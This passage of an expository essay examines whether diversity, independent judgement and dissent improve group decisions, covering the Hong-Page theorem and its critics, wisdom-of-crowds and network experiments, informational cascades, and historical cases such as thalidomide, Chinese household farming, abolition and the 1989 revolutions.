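Suppose that half of a large pool are copies of Ann and half are copies of Bob. The three best performers are all Anns, and together they still average 37.5. A team with at least one of each always reaches 40. A random team of three is mixed three times out of four and averages 38.1, which is better than the three Anns, but a random team of two averages 36.3, which is worse.

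The mathematician Abigail Thompson's 2014 paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* called Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed. She argued that their theorem was incorrect as stated and close to trivial once repaired, because its assumptions already guarantee that a large random team has someone who can overcome each obstacle and that a team of the best performers does not. She thought the random teams in Hong and Page's computer simulations won because they were random, not because they were diverse. She also objected to using this kind of mathematics outside the field, at a time when diversity was affecting university admissions and hiring.

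Daniel Kuehn replied in "Diversity, Ability, and Democracy" that most of her objections were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she had misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics. However, he found her point about randomness valuable. The philosopher Daniel Singer rejected that point too, and defended the original interpretation in "Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability" (2019).

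The toy example suggests that Singer is right about this. A manager who deliberately picks an Ann and a Bob gets 40 points every time without any randomness, whereas a random draw that produces three Bobs does very badly. Random selection helps only because it tends to produce a mixture. But Thompson seems right that the theorem's conclusion is mostly built into its assumptions. The "best" team consists of clones, and any sensible manager who saw all three Anns stuck at 30 would replace one of them.

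Later critics focused more on how far the result extends. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger, Singer and colleagues deny that the best performers in the model are really experts. In Hong and Page's simulations the value of each solution is random, so being good at one problem does not make a solver good at the next. Holman and colleagues found that the best performers win in a related model where expertise means more, though diverse groups win again if other settings change. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) removes the clones and the random selection, and with revised assumptions arrives at an opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable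 evidence of when.

A coach choosing a relay team should pick the fastest runners, and many people assume that every team works like this. Hong and Page showed that the assumption is not true by definition. That is roughly the lesson the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson drew from their result, and it still stands. It is worth knowing, but it does not establish Page's later claim, in *Making the Difference*, that the billions companies spend on diversity training and outreach make good business sense. That depends on whether a company's problems resemble the model, which is an empirical question.

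### What happens when people see each other's guesses?

People rarely form opinions in isolation. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people learn what others think. They recruited 144 people at a university in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve, and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times, and the experimenters paid for guesses close to the truth. Between rounds, people saw none of the others' guesses for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's guesses for the last two.

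When people in groups of a dozen saw one another's guesses, their own guesses moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. When the guesses were put in order, the truth was also about one place further from the middle than before.

The accuracy of these crowds' first guesses depends on how they are averaged. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 2,644, because a few people guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses much less weight and came to 132. On all six questions the geometric mean and the median guess were too low, a shared bias that averaging cannot remove.

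Page's identity shows that the participants nevertheless gained something. If the variance of their estimates falls while the squared error of the average stays the same, the mean squared individual error must fall by the same amount. So individuals got closer to the truth on average, although the group's average estimate became no more accurate.

Discussion can make individuals more accurate on average while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose the three people who guessed 80, 100 and 150 talk it over, the one who said 150 is the most persuasive, and their guesses change to 110, 115 and 120 respectively. Two of the three are now closer to the true value of 100, and the mean squared individual error has fallen from 966.7 to 241.7. But the person who was exactly right is now off by 15, and the group's average has moved from 110 to 115, raising its squared error from 100 to 225.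 The true value now lies outside the range of their guesses.

*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed six published experiments containing 2,236 trials, in each of which one group answered one question before and after communicating. Guesses became more alike in 90% of the trials. Individuals usually became more accurate, even when the group's average became less so. If chatbots have the same effect, asking users whether the chatbot improved their answers would not reveal the group's loss of accuracy.

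Social influence can, however, improve a group's average estimate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, put more than 1,300 people into online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In a decentralised network, everyone saw the guesses of the same number of others. In a centralised network, everyone saw the guesses of one person at the hub. In the control condition, people revised their guesses alone.

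The average guess became more accurate in the decentralised networks, seemingly because people who started out further from the truth revised their guesses more, which moved the average towards those who were nearly right. In the centralised networks, the group drifted towards whatever the person at the hub believed, which generally made it less accurate. These results fit the opinion-leader model well, but are hard to reconcile with the view that all influence is bad for crowds.

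The shape of the network explains only part of the effect, because Lorenz and colleagues also treated all their participants alike and found no real improvement. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in all and found that the effect depends on the combination of how centralised the network is and how the first guesses are distributed. For instance, if most people start too low and a few start far too high, listening to one person can be better or worse than listening to everybody, depending on where the truth lies. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models the Zurich experiment, likewise concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad without knowing how accurate and varied the group was beforehand.

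The largest test had similarly mixed results. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* reports more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. Overall, the crowd did better than its average member, but the size of its advantage varied widely between questions. Seeing other people's answers sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate.

Discussing estimates may improve them more than just exchanging numbers, because people can give reasons. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), language models used 14 photographs to estimate how many plastic disks were in a jar. Seeing each other's numbers made their estimates somewhat more accurate, and deliberating made them much more accurate. The paper cites human experiments from 2018 and 2026 that had the same result.

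### Do diverse teams perform better?

All these experiments use questions with known answers, and most let people influence each other only a little. Teams at work have to argue, divide tasks and get along. Diversity might help them by supplying more ideas, or hurt them by causing misunderstanding and conflict.

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, after a search of the literature in 13 languages. The average correlation between a team's diversity and its performance was 0.024, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but accounts for less than a tenth of one per cent of the differences in performance. The correlation was 0.014 for demographic diversity, such as differences in age or gender; 0.020 for cognitive diversity; and 0.042 for job-related diversity, such as differences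 in role or length of service.

Results vary a lot around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between diversity and performance lies between −0.17 and 0.22 in 80% of cases, so some diverse teams did noticeably better and others noticeably worse. The correlation was somewhat more positive when tasks were complex or called for creativity, which fits the theory, but these differences were also small. Studies designed to test the effect of diversity found stronger links than studies that only happened to record it, which is a reason to be suspicious of the more favourable findings.

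This is a fairly strong reason not to tell managers that more diverse teams generally perform better, but it is weaker evidence against the theorems. The results are mostly correlations, so they do not show what would happen to a given team if its membership changed. Nearly half of the samples were management teams, and the measures of cognitive diversity mainly recorded how much education people had and what they had studied, not whether they made different mistakes. An executive with an engineering degree and another with a law degree may have spent twenty years in the same industry, reading the same reports, and may well make the same mistakes on the questions that matter most to their company.

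## How does experimenting differently keep a group from settling on a mistake?

Condorcet's voters answer one question once, but doctors, farmers and governments face the same choice year after year and can see what others chose. That gives them many chances to notice a mistake. It also gives each of them a reason to follow the others, and if they all do, they won't produce the evidence that would show they are wrong.

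### Why would sensible people ignore their own evidence?

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how reasonable people choosing one after another can all make the same wrong choice, even if none of them cares about fitting in.

Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor has her own evidence, perhaps from a few patients, and such evidence is right 70% of the time. She can see the earlier doctors' decisions but not their evidence.

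1. The first doctor follows her own evidence, since she has nothing else to go on.
2. The second doctor can work out what the first one's evidence was. If his own agrees with it, he does what she did. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the first two both adopted the treatment. The first must have had favourable evidence and the second probably did, which makes it 75% likely that the treatment is better. If the third doctor's own evidence is unfavourable, the figure falls to 57%, which is still more than half. So she adopts the treatment whatever happened to her own patients.
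4. The fourth doctor knows that the third would have adopted it anyway, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the position she was in and makes the same choice, and so does everyone after him.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. If the first two doctors make different choices, the third is back in the first one's position, but a cascade usually starts soon. Even if everybody's evidence is barely better than a coin toss, the chance that ten people will choose without starting a cascade is less than 0.1%.

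Their formulas also give the chance that the cascade is the wrong one:

| How often each person's evidence is right | One person alone is wrong | A long queue ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 75% | 25% | 19% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

A queue of a million people is therefore only slightly more reliable than the person at the front. A large enough group of Condorcet's independent voters would almost never be wrong. The people in the queue have just as much evidence as the same number of independent voters, but almost none of it reaches the others.

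### Why a cascade is easy to break

A little new evidence can stop a cascade that has lasted for years, because only the first few decisions carry any information. Suppose a health ministry publishes one unfavourable result, no more reliable than a single doctor's private evidence. The chance that the treatment is better drops from 75% to 57%. The next doctor whose own evidence is unfavourable puts the chance at 36% and rejects the treatment. The ministry's result gives doctors a reason to use their own evidence again, even though it doesn't prove that the treatment is bad, and later doctors can then learn from their decisions.

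Dissent without evidence is less useful. If a doctor in the middle of a cascade refuses the treatment, the others in the model assume she has made a mistake and keep adopting it. But if they know she is better informed than they are, they will take her refusal into account. In the example, a doctor whose evidence is right more than 75% of the time should follow it, however many doctors have already adopted the treatment.

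Even infrequent public evidence makes a group more likely to settle on the right choice. When private evidence is right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues give an 81% chance that a queue of 1,000 people is in the correct cascade. The chance rises to 86% if, on average, one public result comes out along the way, and to 98% if ten do. But a weak report that comes out before anybody has decided can make some people worse off. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention the early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol, which set off a craze. A second study ended the craze, and a third then found that oat bran was moderately effective after all.

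Judging by the model, groups also often listen to people in the wrong order. If the best-informed person decides first, everybody copies her at once and nobody else's evidence is used. A group might do better to hear from its experts last, though Bikhchandani and colleagues admit it is hard to see how that order would come about by itself.

All this applies only when people conform because they are learning from each other. If they conform because they fear punishment, or because they gain by doing what others do, each new follower makes the practice harder to dislodge. These cases can be hard to tell apart from outside. One of the paper's possible examples is a New Mexico village where the share of 84 growers using a new hybrid corn rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947. Two years later only 3% were using it, even though it yielded three times as much as the old kind, because the villagers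 had decided that it tasted worse. That could have been a cascade that broke, but it also sounds like growers trying the corn and not liking it.

### Evidence that exists only if somebody acts

In a cascade, people have evidence but keep it to themselves. Often, though, there is no evidence until somebody tries the alternative. A group has to choose between exploration, trying options whose value is uncertain, and exploitation, using the best option known so far. The organisation theorist James March made this trade-off famous in 1991.

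March modelled a firm that holds beliefs about a list of yes-or-no facts. Its employees gradually adopt the firm's beliefs, and the firm's beliefs shift according to what its employees agree on. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reports March's finding that the firm did better when employees adopted its beliefs more slowly, though it took longer to reach agreement. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a staff of only one kind. This makes sense, because the firm can learn only from employees whose beliefs still differ from its own.

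Copying can make a whole group much more likely to abandon a good practice. Suppose ten clinics are testing a practice that really is better, and each has a 20% chance of dropping it after a run of bad luck. If they decide independently, all ten will drop it about once in ten million cases. If nine copy the tenth, all ten will drop it one time in five. If they form two clusters of five, each copying its own leading clinic, all ten will drop it one time in twenty-five.

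Wrongly dropping a good practice is harder to correct than wrongly keeping a bad one. Clinics that keep a bad practice go on collecting results from it and may discover the mistake. But once they have all dropped a good one, they collect no more results from it, so the mistake can last indefinitely.

### Two drugs and a network of doctors

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger in 2007 and 2010 with a model of scientists choosing between two methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model using doctors and drugs. An old drug works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. They start with different degrees of confidence in the new drug. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better, then revises her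 confidence using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

Luck matters a great deal when the drugs are this similar. In about one in ten batches of 1,000 patients, the new drug will work for 480 or fewer. Such a batch will lower a doctor's confidence in the new drug from 52% to 48%, and she will go back to the old one. If all her colleagues see her results, those who were equally unsure will go back too, unless someone else's results offset hers. Once every doctor is using the old drug, nobody gathers any more evidence about the new one.

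Zollman compared networks in which everybody sees everybody's results with circles in which each doctor sees only those of two neighbours. The circles took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug. A misleading batch reached only a few doctors at a time, so others kept using the new drug long enough for its true success rate to show. (Zollman had in mind the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after one large and mistaken study in 1954.)

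He also found that stubbornness could have the same effect. Doctors who started out very sure of themselves did not change drugs after one bad batch of results, and they did best when everybody shared results. But very stubborn doctors in a circle did worse, because too many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a group needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

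### When does the structure of the network matter?

People often cite Zollman's result as a reason for scientists to communicate less. Rosenstock and colleagues reran his model with other parameter values and found that sparse networks helped only under narrow conditions.

With six doctors and 1,000 patients per round, the circle's advantage was only about two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients, and it effectively vanished at 53%. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original 50.1%, the circle always settled on the better drug and the complete network did so 99.12% of the time. But the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

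The advantage was greatest when there were few doctors, each saw few patients per round, and the drugs were almost equally good. In most such cases, a mistake does little harm. With Zollman's numbers, a group that settles on the wrong drug fails one extra patient in a thousand. That adds up over enough patients, but it is far smaller than the gap between Vienna's two maternity clinics, which doctors in this model would have noticed within a few rounds however they were connected.

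Rosenstock and colleagues call less communication a "robustly poor recommendation" because a research community cannot know whether two treatments are almost equally good before testing them. They point out that recruiting more researchers or collecting more data makes the group more accurate without the long delay. It also helps if people sometimes test the option they think is worse. In a related model where everyone did this fairly often, the complete network did better than the circle. That model is closer to how medicine tries to work, since a clinical trial assigns some patients to each treatment regardless of what its doctors expect.

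They accept Zollman's more general point, that temporary disagreement helps, because it held up across the different models.

### Is transient diversity a general principle?

Smaldino and colleagues claim that anything which keeps a group's solutions diverse for longer will improve the one that the group eventually agrees on. Their evidence comes mainly from several families of models, including March's and Zollman's.

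One of the most popular models treats a problem as a landscape, in which each possible solution is a place and better solutions are higher up. Each person keeps moving uphill. Everyone eventually reaches the top if there is only one hill, but if there are many, a person can get stuck on a low one, because every step from its summit leads down. In the usual version, called an NK landscape, a solution consists of N yes-or-no choices, and K measures how much the effect of each choice depends on the others. The higher K is, the more hills there are.

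David Lazer and Allan Friedman put networks of searchers on such landscapes in 2007. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) reports that on moderately rugged ones, their groups scored lower on average when the network spread solutions more efficiently. Everybody moved to the highest hill found so far and stopped looking. On simple problems the more efficient networks did better, because the first searcher to find the top only had to tell the others.

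A sparse network is one of many ways to keep a group from agreeing too quickly. Starting from different places and searching by different methods also help. So do some habits that look like faults in an individual. Groups in these models do better when people make mistakes in copying each other, or stick to their own idea unless somebody else's is a lot better. Mild distrust of outsiders can help too, although strong distrust can leave the group polarised. All of these slow the group down, so a group that needs an answer soon may be better off agreeing quickly on a mediocre one.

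The word "anything" is too strong, since Smaldino and colleagues list exceptions themselves. The benefits of these ways of slowing agreement do not simply add up, so a group that already has one of them may do better with a dense network, as Zollman's stubborn doctors did. The models also assume that people want the same outcome and can agree on which of two solutions is better, which makes comparing solutions easier than it was in Vienna, where it took years.

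*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) added temporary dissent to groups of language models. With an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, the results were as the principle predicts. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, more varied answers alone were not enough, and dissent helped only when the models also revised their positions.

### Do people behave like the models?

Experiments with human groups have given conflicting results. In 2008 Winter Mason and two colleagues found what the landscape models predict. Fully connected groups did best on problems with one solution, while groups whose members had mostly local links and a few long-distance ones did best on problems with several local peaks.

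Mason and Duncan Watts published a much bigger test in 2012. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional landscape for high scores and shared their findings through different networks. People who could learn from others did better than people who searched alone. But the groups whose networks spread information fastest did best, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a landscape that should have favoured slower networks.

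Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, found the reverse. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six tried to cure an imaginary virus by mixing six ingredients. A mixture that worked could be used as an ingredient in the next one, and the best cures required two intermediate discoveries.

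In the fully connected groups, everybody could see everybody else's mixtures. The other groups, according to *Collective minds*, worked as three separate pairs that swapped members twice during the experiment. None of the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, while more than half of the partly connected ones did. (ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) gives the figure as 58% of the members of those groups. It is more likely 58% of the groups, since 144 students make 24 groups and seven out of twelve is 58%.)

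The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. In Mason and Watts's landscape, a person who hears about a better spot can go there, and loses nothing by having searched somewhere else first. In the virus task, the best cure combines discoveries from two separate lines of work, so a group that puts all its effort into the first promising line never makes the second discovery. Three isolated pairs are more likely to pursue different lines, and when they swap members, people who know different halves of the answer may meet. Without the swaps, the pairs could not combine their discoveries.

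The people also behaved differently from the agents in the models. Smaldino and colleagues note that Mason and Watts's fully connected players kept trying different things, whereas simulated agents would all have copied the leader. In a similar experiment by Jesse Shore and colleagues in 2015, people watched their neighbours and avoided searching the same places. If people spread out on their own initiative, a dense network lets them share discoveries quickly without all settling on the same solution too soon.

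This saves the principle of transient diversity but makes it harder to test. A sparse group's success counts as evidence for it, and so does a dense group's success if someone can find enough variety in its members' choices. A fair test would have to measure how varied the choices were in each group and check whether that variety predicts success, whatever the network.

How people learn from each other matters at least as much as whom they can see. In a landscape model from 2016, Barkoczi and Galesic gave their agents different rules for copying. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* reports that dense networks are better when people adopt the solution that most others propose, and sparse ones are better when they copy whoever is doing best. Following the majority could leave room for independent search, even though it sounds more conformist, because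 agents who looked at only a few others often found no majority among them and so went on searching for themselves.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. In its model, sparse networks do better when people mainly copy each other's answers, and dense networks do better when people mainly work together to find solutions they wouldn't have reached alone. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* models how a culture accumulates skills. In that model, the average payoff was highest when people had a moderate number of neighbours.

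In all the groups that got stuck, members adopted the current best answer as soon as they saw it and stopped trying anything else. These findings don't yield a rule about how connected a society should be.

### How many people does it take to change a convention?

A group can find a better practice and still not switch to it, especially if the first people to change lose out. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how large a determined minority must be to change what everybody else does.

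The experimenters recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both members of a pair typed a name for a face they were shown. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Each group soon agreed on one name. The experimenters then sent in confederates who stuck to a different name.

The confederates failed to establish the new name in all five groups where they made up less than 25% of the members. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the other members were using it. They succeeded in the other five groups, where they made up between 25% and 31%, and won over at least 72% of the rest. Two of the groups matched except that one had a single extra confederate, and the confederates succeeded only in that one.

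Centola and colleagues explain the sudden change with a model in which each person remembers roughly her last twelve partners and uses the name she expects to earn her the most. The chance that she meets the new name in more than half of twelve encounters is about one in 1,500 if 15% of her partners use it, and about one in 70 if 25% do. Each person who switches, even briefly, makes the next switch more likely, so a small increase in the minority can lead the whole group to switch.

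They warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, it depends on how far back people remember, and it rises slightly if people are attached to the old convention. The experiment also had only ten groups, and the largest minority that failed was 21%, so it gives only an approximate threshold.

It takes far more people to change a convention like this than to break a cascade. A doctor in a cascade wants to know which treatment works, so one good piece of evidence may change her mind. A player in the naming game would lose money by using a new name too early, even if she were certain that the group would later adopt it. Many real practices depend on both evidence and coordination. A surgeon may be convinced that a new technique works but be unable to use it until the nurses and the hospital's suppliers change too.

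The new names in this experiment were no better than the old ones, so the confederates were not correcting a mistake. They could have replaced a good convention with a bad one in the same way. Centola and colleagues suggest that governments may already be trying something similar. They cite research on how the Chinese government uses small groups of anonymous commenters to steer online discussion away from grievances and towards national pride.

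## Which historical mistakes were corrected because some people acted differently?

Anyone who credits dissenters with correcting a real mistake has to estimate what would have happened without them, because history can't be rerun. Zollman could compare thousands of runs of his model, with and without the variety that helped its doctors. The estimate is easier to make for some historical mistakes than for others.

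### Thalidomide

In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative it advertised as completely harmless. Doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold the drug in 46 countries and that it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had been at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a month. A drug went to market automatically if the agency did not reject it within 60 days, according to Smithsonian Magazine. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that Kelsey rejected the application four times for lack of adequate data, while a Merrell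 executive pestered her with calls and visits and complained to her boss. In February 1961 she read a doctor's letter about patients whose nerves the drug seemed to have damaged, which led her to ask for proof that it would not harm a fetus. Merrell gave up on its fifth attempt, when doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to birth defects, and the drug did not go on sale.

Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects. She differed from officials elsewhere in what she demanded, and she could demand it under a law that Congress passed in 1938, after a medicine containing an antifreeze ingredient killed 107 people. West Germany had no effective drug laws or oversight, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

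The contrast between the two countries helped to hide the drug's danger, unlike the contrast between the two clinics in Vienna, which had exposed one. *The History of Thalidomide* describes how a German paediatrician named Weicker collected details of 20 affected babies in August 1961 and found that five of the mothers had mentioned thalidomide. He stopped suspecting the drug because America had no such babies and somebody had wrongly told him that it was widely used there. His reasoning was sound, and if he had known that the drug was not widely used in America, the same comparison would have made it the chief suspect three months earlier.

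The doctors who identified thalidomide as the cause did not need evidence from America. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with similar malformed limbs between 4 May and 8 June 1961. He found that all three mothers had taken the drug and persuaded his hospital to stop using it within days. He also asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence was too weak to justify the expense. In Germany, Widukind Lenz independently reached the same conclusion and wrote to the manufacturer, Grünenthal, on 16 November. The drug was withdrawn from the German and British markets that month. A leading expert on birth defects still had doubts the following April. He later wrote that the real proof came when the epidemic disappeared after the drug did. Countries that had all acted alike could also have gathered that evidence.

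So the correction would almost certainly have come without Kelsey, but her refusal limited the damage in the meantime. The FDA later found 17 American cases, ten of them linked to samples that Merrell sent to doctors for "investigational" use. West Germany, with less than a third of the US population, had about 5,000.

Her example probably mattered more for correcting a second mistake, letting companies sell drugs without first getting approval. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959 but had won little support for reform. In July 1962 his staff learned of Kelsey's dealings with Merrell and leaked the story to *The Washington Post*. By October President Kennedy had signed a law requiring the FDA's approval before a drug could be sold. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* likewise says the near miss helped pass a bill that was already pending.

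None of this tells us how strict a regulator should be. One who rejected every application would have stopped thalidomide too, along with penicillin.

### Household farming in China

In 1958 the Chinese Communist Party moved most of the country's peasants into communes as part of the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly. About 30 million people starved. Meng, Qian and Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, calculate that the country produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that death rates were higher in the regions that produced more food per head, the opposite of the usual pattern. They attribute this to a central government that could not easily collect new information or respond to it. If officials decide in advance how much grain to take from each region, a fertile region must hand over a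 great deal even when its harvest fails.

Local officials made this worse by exaggerating their harvests. Because of these exaggerations, *Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng et al., 2015) estimates production from weather and soil. Reporting bad news was also unsafe. Mao dismissed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, after he criticised the Great Leap Forward in the summer of 1959.

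Household farming eventually replaced the communes. Each household farmed its own plot and kept whatever was left after meeting the state's quota. Anhui, one of the provinces where the most people had died, tried a version of this in 1961, but Mao stopped it the next year.

Household farming came back to Anhui in the winter of 1978, when farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land. The World of Chinese's *The Xiaogang Experiment* reports that the county party secretary investigated the following April and chose to ignore the arrangement. One of the farmers told Sixth Tone that police had questioned him about his motives, and that most of the thousands of people who later visited called the villagers capitalists and counterrevolutionaries. The only people who supported them were a few farmers who had seen that other farmers like themselves were better off.

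Fortunately for Xiaogang, the party leader of its province, Anhui, was Wan Li. *Introduction of the Household Responsibility System in Contemporary China* (Gaofeng Meng, 2024) describes his part at length. The official model was Dazhai, a collectivised village that nearly a third of China's counties were copying by early 1978. Wan thought the model was ruining Anhui. He sent a deputy to a national conference on Dazhai with instructions to listen and say nothing. That November Chen Yonggui, a vice-premier whose career depended on the Dazhai model, attacked Wan's policies, and Wan proposed that each of them go his own way and "see which way works best".

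The change then spread quickly. According to *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, the share of production teams farming by household rose from 1.02% at the end of 1979 to 98% at the end of 1983. Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, attributes about half of the growth in farm output between 1978 and 1984 to the end of collective farming. He used figures for separate provinces, a method that works only because the provinces did not all change at once. Some economists think he gives the reform too much credit and agricultural research too little. However, Bai and Kung (2014), in *The shaping of an institutional choice*, point out that collectives were better at providing irrigation and so could cope better with bad weather.

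Historians disagree about whether peasants or Deng Xiaoping should get the credit. Gaofeng Meng argues that it took peasants, local officials and central leaders together, and the failure of 1961 supports him. The same province tried much the same thing twice, and it survived the second time because Mao was dead, Wan was protecting it, and Deng, Wan's patron, was winning the struggle for power. Because so many farmers were hungry and the idea kept reappearing, I expect household farming would have returned somewhere even if nobody in Xiaogang had signed anything. The village is also an origin story that the state likes to tell. WABE reports that the farmers' contract is now in a museum and that Chinese children learn about it at school.

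### Abolishing slavery

A slave owner could not have learned from his harvests that slavery was wrong. Enslaved people were best placed to know, and they ran away and rebelled, but nobody in power had asked their opinion. In the eighteenth century, it was unusual for free people to refuse to take part in slavery.

Quakers were among the first to reject slavery as a group. In 1776 the Philadelphia meeting forbade its members to own slaves, and nine of the twelve men who founded the main British abolition society in 1787 were Quakers. Quakers who gave up their slaves and stayed in business also showed that it was possible to do without them. Defenders of the slave trade claimed that it trained sailors for the navy, so Thomas Clarkson went through ships' muster rolls and showed that sailors in the trade died at a very high rate.

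Campaigners against the slave trade collected around 400,000 signatures on petitions in 1792. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, paying £20 million to the owners and nothing to the slaves. The British navy seized other countries' slave ships, and British diplomats bullied or bribed those countries' governments into signing treaties against the trade. James Fitzjames Stephen, who thought that force changed more behaviour than argument did, could have cited this as evidence.

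Historians have debated whether Britain would have ended slavery without a campaign against it. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave slavery up when the West Indian plantations were in decline and it was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were doing well in 1807, when Britain abolished the slave trade, and that abolition damaged them. Most historians now agree with him at least about the plantations' health. If he is right, economics alone cannot explain the decision. Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that this dislike became a movement only after the loss of the American colonies made Britons anxious to prove their virtue. William MacAskill, who worries about societies locking in bad values,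 draws on Brown to argue that slavery might well have lasted into the present.

Britain was not alone in acting against slavery. Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. France abolished slavery in 1794, by which time the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had freed themselves by force, but it brought slavery back in 1802. These societies traded with each other and read each other's pamphlets, so they count as far fewer than four independent cases of a society reaching the same answer.

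A modern economy can still use forced labour, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both did on an enormous scale. Some countries would probably have abolished slavery without the British campaign, but it is much less clear that nearly all of them would have done so within a century.

### Dissent that nobody could see

The communist governments of eastern Europe fell within months of each other in 1989, and hardly anybody had seen it coming. Millions of people who disliked their government had marched in its parades, hiding what they wanted for fear of what others might do to them. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, and in "Now Out of Never" (1991) he used it to explain why the collapse was such a surprise.

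In Kuran's model, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before she will join. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first protests regardless, which makes 10%. Nobody else will join at 10%, so the government looks safe.

Now suppose that an official is rude to the second person and her threshold falls to 10%. She joins, which brings the protest to 20% of the group. That is enough for the third person to join, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street. But if the third person's threshold had been 30%, the protest would have stopped at two people. The day before, an observer would have seen only one protester in either group.

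East Germans could already see that communism was working badly, because they could compare their lives with those on West German television every evening. The early protesters showed them how many others agreed, and the Monday marches in Leipzig grew from several thousand people in late September to 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November. Hungary's government also helped by acting differently. It opened the border with Austria to East Germans that September, which gave them a way to leave and caused a crisis for their rulers.

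Whether these governments would have fallen anyway depends a lot on Mikhail Gorbachev, who had made it fairly clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. The Chinese government also faced huge protests that year, but it sent in the army in June and is still in power. Kuran's theory can explain both outcomes, since the fear of being shot raises everybody's threshold. But it can explain almost any outcome this way, because nobody can measure the thresholds in advance. Kuran accepted this and predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise people.

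This case shows how hard it can be to measure a society's diversity of thought. A survey of what East Germans said in public in 1988 would have wrongly suggested that there was very little.

### Did Europe benefit from being divided?

Several historians make a much larger claim for acting differently. They think Europe overtook the rest of the world partly because nobody ever ruled all of Europe. The idea is old (David Hume thought in 1742 that learning did best among neighbouring independent states), but its best-known recent defenders are Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), and Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019).

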